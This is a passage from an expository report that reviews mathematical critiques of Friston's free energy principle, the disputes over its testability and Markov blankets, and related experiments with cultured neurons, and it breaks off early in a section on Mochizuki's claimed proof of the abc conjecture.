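4. Compare steps 2 and 3. If surprisal and free energy give the same motion, the difference between them, which is the divergence of the belief from the posterior, must have zero slope in the internal and active directions.
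5. Conclude that the belief equals the posterior.
6. Interpret this equality as the internal variables appearing to have solved a problem of Bayesian inference.

In the 2013 version, the belief belonged to the internal state itself, but in the later version that Millidge and colleagues explain, it belongs to the *most likely* internal state for a given state of the blanket.

### Two definitions of a Markov blanket

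In 2013 Friston defined the Markov blanket by which variables influence which. In the 2019 monograph he instead required the internal and external variables to be statistically independent once the blanket's state is known. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither condition implies the other.

A smaller example, invented for this report, shows why. Let b be a boundary variable, e an external one and i an internal one:

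db/dt = −b + noise

de/dt = b − e + noise

di/dt = b − i + noise

So b decays towards zero at unit rate, while e and i each follow b and never touch each other. The three noises are independent and have unit diffusion, which means that each adds 2 to its variable's variance per unit of time. At steady state the variances and covariances have stopped changing, and setting their rates of change to zero gives:

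- 0 = 2 − 2 var(b), so var(b) = 1
- 0 = var(b) − 2 cov(e,b), so cov(e,b) = 0.5, and cov(i,b) is the same
- 0 = 2 + 2 cov(e,b) − 2 var(e), so var(e) = 1.5, and var(i) is the same
- 0 = cov(i,b) + cov(e,b) − 2 cov(e,i), so cov(e,i) = 0.5

All the distributions here are bell curves, so the covariance that remains once b is known is

cov(e,i) − cov(e,b) × cov(i,b) / var(b) = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25

This would have to be zero for b to be a Markov blanket in the statistical sense. It isn't, because e and i both respond to b with a delay and so both depend on its earlier values. For example, a radiator might heat two rooms with no door between them. If the radiator is cold now but one room is warm, the radiator was probably on recently, so the other room is probably warm too.

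Two variables can also directly influence each other and still be independent given a blanket. Suppose e and i also repel each other, with 0.175i subtracted from the rate of change of e and 0.175e from that of i. The covariance that remains between e and i given b is then almost exactly zero, so b is very nearly a statistical blanket between them. Biehl and colleagues give an example in which all four variables directly influence one another and the internal and external ones are still independent given the other two.

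### A dropped term, a false lemma and a flat slope

For the rest of their analysis, Biehl and colleagues assumed that both conditions hold, which gave the later steps their best chance.

Step 2 still fails. Because of the circulating part of the flow, an active variable's motion can depend on how surprisal changes in the sensory or internal direction, and the 2013 equations omit those terms. The 2019 monograph restored some of them, but not enough. One fix is to assume that the omitted terms are zero. But the strongest such assumption in the later papers, combined with the 2013 rules about influence, makes the four sets of variables interact in a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal. For the walker in the wood, the eardrum could then affect the brain only through the muscles. Biehl and colleagues doubt that the words "sensory" and "active" still fit such a system.

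The lemma in step 3 fails in a simple system where the active variable pushes the external one at half strength and nothing else interacts. When the active variable has the value a, the external one averages a/4. The internal variable is isolated noise, so a belief that depends only on it can't change with a. The divergence therefore varies with a, and the active variable does not move as the lemma requires. If the belief may also depend on the blanket, the lemma becomes true but trivial, since one can set the belief equal to the posterior.

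The mistake in step 5 is to treat flat ground as the bottom of a valley. Biehl and colleagues describe a chain of four variables in which the external variable, given all the others, follows a bell curve centred on half the sensory value s, with variance 1. As the "belief", take a bell curve with the same variance that is always centred on m, whatever happens. The divergence is then

½ (m − s/2)²

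The active and internal variables don't appear in this formula, so its slope with respect to them is zero, as step 4 requires. But the divergence is 2 nats when m = 0 and s = 4, and 50 nats when m = 10 and s = 0. A walker whose opinion about bears stayed the same whatever the walker heard would pass the test in step 4.

A later paper repeated the argument for variables together with their rates of change. Biehl and colleagues showed how to translate their counterexamples into that setting, so the new version doesn't avoid them.

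They left open whether anyone could fix the faults, and they called the newer version, which uses the most likely internal state, "a different proposal" to which their objections to the lemma do not apply. But they pointed out that this state is calculated from the blanket alone, so it isn't clear in what sense the internal variables, rather than the blanket, encode anything about the outside.

### What Friston, Da Costa and Parr conceded

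In February 2020, Karl Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr posted a reply, *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They wrote that some of the observations by Biehl and colleagues "are correct and none confound the FEP".

They conceded that the two conditions do not imply each other, and said that the principle applies only where both hold. They also granted that early formulations had not made this explicit, and called much of the critique "completely understandable in light of this omission". In a footnote they mentioned that the 2019 monograph had not been externally peer reviewed and "contains at least one technical error", which they did not identify.

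Their repair restricts which variables circulating flow may link. It may link external variables with sensory ones, as when the eardrum vibrates with the air, and active variables with internal ones, as in the brain circuits that pace breathing. It may not link external or sensory variables with active or internal ones. Under this rule the blanket exists, and the senses can still act directly on the brain.

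The rule excludes some of the counterexamples. The system with an isolated internal variable breaks it because circulation links the active and external variables. The example with b, e and i breaks it because circulation links b equally to e and to i, and the rule permits only one of these links, whether b counts as sensory or active. On this view, these systems do not refute the principle, because they are not the kind of "thing" it is about.

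The example of the unchanging belief still stands, because that system has no circulating flow. Friston and his co-authors replied to it that the size of the divergence does not matter, because adding a constant to free energy leaves its slopes, and so the motion, unchanged. They are right about the motion, but Friston had claimed in 2013 that the belief *equals* the posterior, and the description of the motion as inference depended on that claim. If a "belief" can be 50 nats away from the right answer without changing the motion, the motion is not evidence that the system has inferred anything.

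The authors reply that there are two ways to keep the interpretation. One is to stipulate that the belief is the posterior, which makes the inference exact, but then nobody can say what form the belief takes. The other is to assume a convenient form for the belief, but then the motion follows the slope of free energy only approximately. They add that the principle is "not claiming that self-organisation to steady-state minimises variational free energy", only that one can always read such self-organization as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference". This reading applies only on average, much as researchers average a brain's responses to many repetitions of a stimulus.

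This claim is much weaker than the one most readers would take from the 2013 paper. The two sides mostly agreed about the mathematics and disagreed about what it had been meant to prove. A reader who could not follow the equations would have seen a proof in one paper that the lemma is wrong and an assurance in another that nothing was wrong with the principle, and could not easily have told that both could be defended.

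### Linear systems and the published comments

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examined how often systems meet the extra conditions that the principle may require. It studied the simplest suitable systems, those with linear equations and weak coupling, where exact calculations are possible. Aguilera and colleagues thought that conditions that fail in these systems are unlikely to hold in more complicated ones.

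They found that the steady-state blanket holds approximately when the coupling is very weak, and breaks down as it gets stronger, except for special combinations of parameters. The first term to spoil it comes from boundary variables that drive both the inside and the outside, as b does in the three-variable example. Changing how hard b pushes on e and i gives these results:

| Strength of b's push | Covariance of e and i, given b | Correlation of e and i, given b |
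| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

At a strength of 0.1 the blanket is nearly perfect, but then the boundary passes on very little to either side.

The limits on circulating flow are even stricter. In these linear systems, the form that leads most directly to free energy requires every influence between the sets of variables to be symmetric, so the organism must act on its surroundings exactly as they act on it. Aguilera and colleagues consider this highly unusual for living things, which depend on differences between inside and outside, such as those between the two faces of a cell membrane.

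Their other main objection applies even where the blanket exists. To get from the flow to inference, some papers used the same symbol for both the average rate at which a variable changes, given the blanket, and the rate at which the best estimate of that variable changes. Suppose b is 2 in the original three-variable example. Then e averages 1, and e changes at the rate b − e, so on average it is rising at a rate of 1. But the best estimate of e is always b/2. Leaving aside the noise, b is falling towards zero at a rate of 2, so the estimate is falling at a rate of 1. The two rates have opposite signs, so an equation that is correct for one can be badly wrong for the other.

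Friston and colleagues had already weakened their claim to say that inference appears only on average. Aguilera and colleagues replied that this doesn't solve the problem, because averaging over all the ways of reaching a given blanket state discards the system's history. They describe a two-variable system that spirals in towards its resting point even though the average flow suggests that it is moving away.

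*Physics of Life Reviews* published the critique in 2022 with several comments. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) called its results accurate but denied that they undermine the principle. They traced the confusion of the two rates to "an unfortunate notational choice" in a 2020 paper by Parr, Da Costa and Friston, and said that the principle does not depend on equating them. The principle as its defenders now state it may not depend on the equality, but Aguilera and colleagues had pointed out that a later step in the published derivation uses it. That step carries the result from the outside of the system to the inside, and it still needs a new argument after the symbol is corrected.

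Ramstead and Sakthivadivel add that the principle says nothing about whether systems really minimize free energy or whether we can merely describe them that way. This protects it from the critique, at the cost of making it less informative about any particular organism. (It also bears on whether an experiment could ever count against it.)

*Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) addresses the other objection by working out exactly when an absence of direct influence does give a blanket, for systems whose steady state is a bell curve. For a blanket to exist under the rule about circulating flow, the product of two matrices must be zero. One matrix describes how circulation links the external variables to the sensory ones, and the other how the sensory variables depend statistically on the internal ones. In a large system with only local interactions, both matrices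 consist mostly of zeros, so their few non-zero entries will rarely be multiplied together and the product will usually be zero.

The derivation is an advance because it replaces a vague hope with a checkable condition. The argument about size is less convincing because it depends on the non-zero entries being in random positions. A boundary connects the two sides, so the same boundary variables may well have links to both. In the three-variable example, adding a thousand unrelated variables would leave the remaining covariance at 0.25. Heins and Da Costa themselves say that whether local coupling fairly describes real systems depends on prior assumptions, and they leave realistic models to future work.

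Friston's own comment, "Very particular", instead dismissed the results on the ground that linear equations describe living systems poorly, according to *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022). Aguilera and colleagues therefore tested two nonlinear systems with no direct link between inside and outside.

The first system was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, sets of three equations known for their chaotic behaviour. Friston and others had earlier reported a blanket there, but only when a bell curve was used to approximate the true probabilities. Ten million simulated trajectories, analysed without that approximation, showed no blanket. The second system was a network of six on–off units. The blanket was exact when the connections were symmetric, which let the network reach equilibrium, but it failed when they were asymmetric,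 and the failure tended to be larger the further the network was from equilibrium. This suggests the theory may not apply well to living things, which have to stay out of equilibrium to survive.

Both systems have only six variables, so blankets could still become common in very large ones. Conor Heins co-wrote this paper, the comment with Da Costa, and Friston's 2022 restatement of the theory. Biehl, Aguilera and their co-authors all thanked Friston for feedback on drafts. This contact between the two sides probably helped them agree on the results so quickly.

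### Blankets over whole histories

The most successful repair, in Friston and colleagues' 2022 restatement, redefines the blanket so that it separates the whole paths that variables take over a period of time. If the inside and outside never influence each other directly and their noises are independent, then their paths are independent given the path of the blanket and the starting state of every variable. The proof takes only a few lines and doesn't assume a steady state.

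This works for the three-variable example. Given the entire past of b, e and i vary only through their own separate noises, so the covariance of 0.25 drops to zero. If you have a complete record of when the radiator was on, you learn nothing more about the second room by measuring the first.

The new definition also makes better biological sense. Biehl and colleagues note that under the steady-state definition, the internal variables can't predict the outside any better than the blanket does at that moment. Taken literally, this rules out memory. A walker who heard a growl a minute ago knows more about the bear than the present vibration of the eardrum reveals. Defining the blanket as a history allows for this, because the history includes the growl.

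But the repair also changes the claim. Independence given a complete history follows almost immediately from the absence of direct influence, so it does little to distinguish organisms from other systems. The 2022 paper also still uses a steady-state blanket for part of its argument, and guarantees that blanket through its definition of "sparse coupling". The definition requires every term in the equation for one variable's influence on another to be zero, not just their sum, which excludes what the authors call "edge cases, in which some non-zero terms cancel".

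In the three-variable example, the direct influence between e and i is zero because two terms, −1/6 and +1/6, cancel, which makes the example an edge case by this definition. But the same cancellation happens for every strength in the table above, and the system is an ordinary one in which two things respond to a third, so the excluded edge cases may not be rare.

A footnote in the restatement adds another restriction, that a system's internal variables must outnumber its sensory ones, and so must its active variables. The authors take this to mean that the principle applies to large things with a nontrivial interior. An animal with millions of light receptors and a few hundred muscles may not meet the second requirement, although this depends on what one treats as a variable, since muscle fibres are far more numerous than muscles.

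The sparse coupling conjecture would connect the two kinds of blanket in large enough systems, and defenders have relied heavily on it. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets", provided one defines them appropriately. Da Costa reports that the conjecture always holds for a class of systems with smoothly varying noise, if one counts the variables' rates of change as part of their state. This is plausible, since the present value of a smooth enough curve, together with all its rates of change, determines its past. But the result doesn't establish whether the conjecture holds for the jagged noise that most of the published proofs assume.

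More recent papers mostly do without the conjecture. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses blankets over paths to identify objects, and warns that systems with such blankets do not generally have them at steady state. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which tries to connect the principle to integrated information theory, also makes inside and outside independent given the blanket's path. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), written for engineers, lists the steady state and the blanket as numbered assumptions. This is more modest than deriving them from a thing's existence, and it shows readers what to check.

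Checking has only just begun. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) tests for conditional independence in a simulated chemical reaction that forms spots which grow and divide, somewhat like cells. It notes that earlier work on lifelike patterns in simulations did not run this test, and it treats the blanket as necessary but not sufficient for saying that a system performs inference. Real cells have far more parts and less tidy boundaries than these spots, and nobody seems to have measured the steady-state condition in a real cell.

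### What is left of the argument

| Claim in the 2013 argument | Where it stands |
| --- | --- |
| With no direct influence between them, inside and outside are independent given the blanket's present state | Refuted; true for whole histories, or with added conditions |
| Internal and active variables move only according to the slope in their own direction | Refuted in general; true if certain circulating flows are absent |
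| Some belief fixed by the current internal state satisfies the free energy lemma | Refuted; replaced by a belief tied to the most likely internal state |
| A zero slope makes the belief equal to the posterior | Refuted; replaced by a definition that makes them equal |
| Anything that exists and has a Markov blanket will appear to infer its surroundings | Narrowed to systems that meet the extra conditions, and to their average behaviour |

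The 2013 proof is wrong, and its critics and its authors agree on most of the reasons. Friston called it heuristic at the time, which partly excuses the error, but readers cited it as the foundation of a general theory. The later versions are mathematically sounder, largely because their authors turned conclusions into assumptions or definitions. Mathematicians often and legitimately repair theorems this way, but the repaired theorem covers only the cases that meet the added conditions. It is still unknown how many living systems meet them.

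The critics found nothing wrong with active inference as a way of building models. Biehl and colleagues say that their results do not affect models in which an agent minimizes free energy by assumption, and the simulated eye that learns to recognize a face still works. Such models also do not need the physics. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) says that Friston's early writings often conflated variational free energy with thermodynamic free energy, which confused many readers, and that one can understand active inference without the thermodynamic kind.

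Aguilera and colleagues also accept that theories such as predictive coding do not depend entirely on the general proof, but they think these theories have drawn much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from it. The critique weakens that support, because a modeller can no longer justify assuming that an animal minimizes free energy by saying that mathematics shows every living thing must do so. The modeller has to show instead that the model fits the animal better than rival models do.

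## Whether the principle can be tested

A model of a particular animal can do worse than a rival model in a test, but the general claim about persisting systems is harder to test. Many of the claim's defenders agree with its critics that no behaviour could refute it, and the two sides mostly disagree about whether this matters.

### A claim that fits a broken thermostat

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A working thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C for 90% of the time and lets it drop to 15 °C for the rest. A broken one leaves the room at 15 °C for 90% of the time and at 20 °C for the rest. In the general version of the theory, a system's long-run behaviour determines the probability of each state, and therefore its surprisal. With the working thermostat, 20 °C has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and 15 °C has 2.303. With the broken one, these values are swapped.

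| Thermostat | Average surprisal, using the room's own probabilities | Average surprisal, using the working room's probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Broken | 0.325 | 2.083 |

The broken thermostat does as well as the working one when judged by its own probabilities. It does badly in the last column, where the probabilities come from the other room. That comparison is a real test, but only of the assumption that the second room "expects" to be at 20 °C. A defender can drop that assumption without giving up the principle.

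Friston and his co-authors answer that physics has principles of this kind too. *On Bayesian Mechanics* compares the free energy principle to the principle of stationary action (or least action). For a thrown ball, the action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the flight. The ball takes a path for which tiny changes make almost no difference to the action, as long as the start point, end point and flight time stay the same. A physicist can't use this principle to predict the path without formulas for the two energies, and if the ball doesn't land where predicted, the physicist corrects the formulas. Similarly, data can count against a model built with the free energy principle, but not against the principle itself.

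The comparison with stationary action is logically sound, but physicists value that principle because of the formulas that go with it. Someone who has measured gravity with one ball can use them to predict the flight of others. For the free energy principle to earn similar standing, a free energy model of an animal in one task would have to predict what the animal does in another, and do it better than models built without the principle.

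*On Bayesian Mechanics* separates the consistency of such principles from the "striking empirical fact" that physical systems appear to conform to the theories people derive from them. Whether cells and brains meet the conditions of the free energy proofs is also a factual question, and the comparison doesn't settle it.

*Response to Karl Friston*, a post on a philosophy blog, compares the principle with Galileo's law of equal heights. A ball that rolls down one slope climbs the facing slope to the same height only in an idealized model without friction, and the post treats the free energy principle as valid in an idealized model too. But anyone can test Galileo's law by polishing the slopes and watching the ball climb closer to its starting height. A similar test of the free energy principle would be to change something measurable, such as the size of a system, and see whether the system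 comes closer to meeting the principle's conditions.

Andrews (2021), a philosopher of science, goes further in *The math is not the territory*, saying that the principle is empty, that this shouldn't be a secret, and that it doesn't count against the framework. Andrews separates the structure of a model from the interpretation that connects it to the world. For example, Alfred Lotka published equations for a type of chemical reaction in 1910, and in 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied when the First World War nearly stopped fishing. If the fish population had changed differently, Volterra's explanation would have been wrong, but the equations would still have been correct as mathematics.

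For Andrews, asking whether the free energy principle is true is like asking whether those equations are true. Only what Andrews calls "FEP models", which add an interpretation, can be tested against evidence. On this view, evidence can't refute the principle itself, but its users also have to stop saying that the mathematics explains how organisms resist decay or what a brain must do, and many haven't.

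In *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, the neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin still asks whether and how the principle could be wrong. Gomez-Marin concedes that a single odd finding can't refute Darwin's theory either, but adds that Darwin grounded the theory firmly in observation.

### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that the free energy principle seems to make a definite statement about organisms’ boundaries because the term "Markov blanket" is used for two things. A "Pearl blanket" is a set of variables in a model that lets a statistician ignore the rest of a network. A "Friston blanket" is a boundary in the world between an organism and its surroundings. They compare the first to a contour line, which exists only on the map, and the second to a river.

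Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. In a network like this, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of the brain's command therefore includes the hammer, and Friston's 2013 labelling scheme makes the hammer one of the patient's sensory states. Treating the spinal neurons as the internal state instead doesn't help, because a kick from somebody else then becomes one of the patient's active states.

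Adding detail to the diagram does not settle where the blanket lies. An obvious objection is that the diagram is too coarse, since the hammer really hits a tendon. If the modeller adds the tendon, the hammer does drop out of the blanket, but nothing about the patient has changed. A finer diagram would move the boundary again. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can simply detect where an organism's blanket lies, because its position depends on modelling choices.

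They find such choices in Friston's simulated primordial soup as well. Friston took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states, although a different cut-off would have given more or fewer internal states. He included the electrochemical influences between particles in the network but left out the mechanical forces that also acted on them. The "sensory" and "active" particles do surround the internal ones, rather like a membrane, but this is not surprising because all the forces in the simulation act only at short range.

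So defenders can either use Pearl blankets, which are uncontroversial but can't settle where a mind or an organism ends, or claim that the blankets are real boundaries, which requires an argument beyond the mathematics.

The journal printed the article with 35 commentaries. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) called the article too gentle and argued that Friston blankets don't achieve what their proponents want, even if one accepts them. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, objected that the distinction is too sharp, because there is a continuum between a tool and a literal boundary. Many scientists probably work somewhere in between, finding a blanket in a model and taking it as a hint that a real boundary is nearby. The hint still has to be checked, for instance by looking for the membrane.

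In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply to the general charge of confusing the map with the territory. They argue that the principle models things that themselves model their surroundings, so it has to include the maps inside those things. This shows that the talk of inner models isn't simply a mistake, but not that a given organism has one.

Defenders of the principle differ on how to describe the distinction between performing inference and merely looking as if one does. *On Bayesian Mechanics* holds that the two cannot meaningfully be told apart, at least without breaking the system's Markov blanket, the boundary between it and its surroundings. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) says that a system can conform to the principle without literally performing inference, and calls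 the inference "a useful explanatory fiction". Neither position gives an experimenter much to look for from outside the blanket. But neuroscientists break the blanket whenever they put an electrode into a brain, and their recordings can favour one account of how the brain works over another.

### Systems without blankets

In "The Markov blanket trick" (2021), Vicente Raja and colleagues argued that the principle doesn't apply to everything. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, restates their argument like this:

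1. If the principle can describe a system, the system has a Markov blanket.
2. Some interesting systems have no Markov blanket.
3. So the principle cannot describe those systems.

Ramstead accepts the logic but rejects the second premise. Ramstead cites a proof by Sakthivadivel and writes that essentially all systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense" as their number of variables grows. This sense is a weaker one, in which blankets are "soft" and let some influence through. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a strict blanket, and it tends to zero as systems get larger. Ramstead suggests that this may help with objects whose boundaries keep changing, such as candle flames.

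This reply also changes the first premise, which now requires only an approximate blanket. Ramstead sets no limit on how approximate the blanket can be for a cell of a given size, and without a limit it is hard to name a large system that would not meet the premise. The principle then survives the objection because having a blanket now does little to distinguish one system from another. Ramstead also grants that Raja and colleagues are largely correct about the limits of the version based on steady states, but says that it is only one of several versions.

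Raja and colleagues had added that other formalisms might serve equally well, such as the maximum entropy principle, under which a modeller chooses the least committed probabilities that agree with what is known. Ramstead answers that the free energy and maximum entropy principles are equivalent, so anyone can convert a model from one form to the other. If so, no data could favour the free energy version, and modellers can use whichever is more convenient. This seems to support Raja's conclusion more than rebut it.

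In 2025 Ramstead and Jeff Beck took a more concrete approach in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They note that most earlier researchers assumed a blanket, and that those who developed methods for finding one looked for it in the steady state, where it is "rarely realized". This seems to conflict with Ramstead's 2022 statement that nearly every large system has one.

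Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels each of many small elements as part of an object's interior, its boundary or its environment. An element's label can change, so a flame can remain the same object while gas passes through it. The algorithm selects labels that make the whole system's behaviour simple to describe. They report that it correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a Lorenz attractor and a simulated cell.

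This partly answers Bruineberg and colleagues, because the boundary now comes from a stated rule that can give a wrong result. People already knew roughly the right answer in these test cases. But the result still depends on which measurements someone feeds into the rule. Beck and Ramstead also write that a blanket indicates a possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts "and nothing else", so finding the blanket of a burning fuse is not evidence that the fuse infers anything.

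### Bacteria, lizards and brains

Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and studies the brain with AI safety in mind, argued in 2023 that the free energy principle isn't useful, though a principle that applies to nearly everything might be. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* criticizes it as a theory of the whole brain. The essay explicitly exempts the hypothesis that the cortex makes predictions and learns from its errors, which Byrnes considers substantive and probably true.

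Byrnes thinks a tautology can be useful. Noether's theorem, which derives a conserved quantity from each symmetry in the laws of physics, is also a tautology, but physicists who try to avoid it end up proving it again as part of another calculation. Byrnes has never met a claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it. Since the principle covers bacteria as well as people, Byrnes also doubts that it is a good first step towards explaining curiosity or borderline personality disorder. Spector and Graham (2022) similarly argue that the principle doesn't identify any variables needed to understand the brain.

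The post offers a quiz as a practical test. Active inference describes a thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. The quiz is to say what happens if the thermostat's spring sticks, or if the heater can switch on only once an hour. Byrnes bets that anyone who thinks of the device as a feedback controller will answer easily, and that even experts in active inference would switch to that way of thinking. Nobody seems to have run the quiz, though it would take little effort.

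A commenter objected that the same reasoning would count against Hamiltonian mechanics, a very general way of writing the laws of motion that applies to both atoms and stars. Byrnes replied that physicists regularly need Hamiltonian mechanics, and that nobody claims it implies that stars burn hydrogen. Papers on free energy, by contrast, often say that an organism learns a model of its environment *in order to* minimize free energy. Byrnes imagines a simple organism in perfectly uniform surroundings. The principle would apply to this organism even though it would have no use for learning, so learning can't be a consequence of the principle.

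*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2023, defends generality as the principle's purpose. Its author values a common vocabulary for agents of any design, including future AI systems whose design nobody knows yet. The author argues that control theory suits engineered machines but gives an incomplete picture of brains and trained neural networks. Active inference includes some forms of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) as a special case, so the author prefers it as the more general theory. But a theory that includes another as a special case can fit anything the other fits, so choosing it for its generality is a matter of taste until the two make different predictions.

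One real disagreement is about brains. Byrnes argues that perceiving and acting need different learning algorithms, because the senses supply the right answer as soon as a prediction fails, but when an action fails, nothing reveals which action would have worked. The reply accepts that the two usually have separate machinery but says they are also worth studying as one coupled system. Both positions can be right, and experiments on learning could show how much the machinery overlaps.

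The reply's author also concedes that the literature "papers over" the step from the principle to active inference, and that it is more coherent to regard active inference as merely inspired by the principle. If so, Byrnes's complaint about the general principle mostly stands, and active inference needs its own evidence.

### Neurons in a dish

The reply cites neurons playing the video game *Pong* in response to a request for a claim about the brain that needs the theory. Brett Kagan and colleagues, including Friston, published this experiment in 2022. They grew human or rodent neurons on a grid of electrodes, used electrical stimulation to signal the ball's position, and let the cells' activity move the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. If neurons act to make their input more predictable, they should learn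 to hit the ball. Kagan and colleagues reported apparent learning within five minutes, but not in the control conditions.

One commenter on the reply was unimpressed because the cultures hit the ball only about once per rally on average, with a paddle that seemed to cover almost half the screen, and had improved very little by the later part of the session. The reply's author admitted to having only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract.

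If the cultures had not improved, that would have counted against the hypothesis that neurons seek predictable input, or at least against this way of testing it, but not against the general principle. A culture that kept missing would have had its own long-run probabilities, and under those its misses would be unsurprising, just as the cold is in the room with the broken thermostat. The improvement that did occur does not single out free energy as the explanation either, because the unpredictable bursts might simply have disturbed the connections between cells until the cells did something that stopped the bursts.

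Takuya Isomura and colleagues, again including Friston, ran a more exacting test in 2023. They stimulated cultured rat neurons with patterns that mixed two hidden sources, and over time some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other. The researchers used the cells' early responses to work out a model the network might be using, then predicted quantitatively how the network's connections would change. The predictions fitted well. Drugs that made the cells more or less excitable disrupted the inference in the way that altered prior beliefs would.

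This experiment could have refuted a particular account of how these networks learn, because the connections could have changed differently. That account starts from a mathematical result that networks of a certain standard form can be described as minimizing free energy. A neuroscientist could therefore accept the same learning rule and make the same predictions without mentioning free energy. The experiment would support the free energy account over a rival only if the rival predicted a different result.

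### Answering one claim with another

These exchanges are hard to follow partly because "the free energy principle" can mean a theorem, a way of building models or a hypothesis about the brain. Defenders may answer the objection that the theorem is empty by citing experiments on neurons, then answer doubts about the experiments by saying that a theorem needs no evidence.

In the LessWrong exchange, the same person gave both answers. Byrnes had demanded a useful claim about the brain, and the reply's author offered the *Pong* experiment. When a commenter questioned the result and called the whole approach obscurantism, the author answered that the experiment had not been offered as evidence, and that the principle "doesn't need any evidence" because it is just a mathematical tool. Each answer is defensible, and the post had distinguished the principle from active inference. But by then the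 commenter had put effort into checking an experiment that, if the second answer is right, had no bearing on whether the principle is true.

Published papers shift in the same way, sometimes from one page to the next. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 article in which Micah Allen and Friston first write that the boundary of a system "can be described as a Markov blanket". On the next page, Allen and Friston write that the system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". The claim has shifted from how a system can be described to what keeps an organism alive. In 2019 Ramstead and others wrote that their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "are ontological", meaning they concern what really exists. Several of Ramstead's later papers present the principle mainly as a modelling method.

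This can happen without bad faith, because authors change their minds, different people defend different versions, and some changes are improvements made in response to criticism. But Bruineberg and colleagues point out that old criticisms may not apply to each new version, so critics have to start again, while readers who learned the theory from older papers keep citing the bolder claims.

Critics also switch between the principle and specific models. Andrews complains that Samuel Gershman set out to assess the principle but mostly examined particular models of the brain, and that Andrew Sims credited the principle with predictions that belong to predictive coding. Andrews compares the resulting theory to an impossible figure, since it is both free of content and a precise account of neural signalling, and both materialist and dualist.

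Some authors separate the principle from the claims they combine with it. Isomura and colleagues describe their paper in its title as an "experimental validation of the free-energy principle", but they state in the abstract that any empirical test also commits the experimenter to a particular account of how cells carry out the inference. Andrews praises Alex Kiefer for describing a 2020 paper as a *conjunction* of the free energy principle and a separate philosophical thesis, that mental states are identical with physical ones. This makes it clear that the thesis needs its own argument and that the mathematics does not depend on it.

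## A disputed proof in number theory

Readers of the free energy principle disagree about what kind of claim it is, whereas Shinichi Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory is supposed to prove a precise one. Mochizuki, a mathematician at the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto, presented it in 2012 as a proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. Most of the mathematicians who say they understand the proof learned it from him or people close to him, and most other experts don't accept it.

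### The abc conjecture

Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser formulated the conjecture in 1985, and Waldschmidt (2026), in *The abc of Number Theory*, gives it as an example of a statement that is easy to formulate and very hard to prove. It concerns sums a + b = c, where a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor, and compares c with the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, each counted once. For 5 + 9 = 14, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, much larger than 14. The product is larger than c in most sums, but for 1 + 8 = 9 the only primes are 2 and 3, and their product is 6, which is smaller than 9.

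The conjecture limits such exceptions. For every ε greater than zero, it allows only finitely many sums in which

c > (product of the primes)^(1 + ε)

The ε has to be there, as nLab's *abc conjecture* shows with a family of sums that starts with 1 + 8 = 9 and squares c each time:

| Sum | Product of the primes | c divided by the product | Power of the product that equals c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
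| 1 + 8 = 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.23 |
| 1 + 80 = 81 | 30 | 2.7 | 1.29 |
| 1 + 6,560 = 6,561 | 1,230 | 5.3 | 1.24 |
| 1 + 43,046,720 = 43,046,721 | 4,035,630 | 10.7 | 1.16 |

The third column grows without limit, so no fixed multiple of the product is always larger than c. The conjecture, which concerns the last column, is that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, c exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many sums.

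### Learning the theory from its author

Mochizuki posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, on his website in August 2012. They build on his earlier work in anabelian geometry, which tries to recover a geometric object from a group of its symmetries, and they add a large new vocabulary ("Hodge theaters", "prime-strips"). That November, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and that whoever claims to have one is responsible for convincing them.

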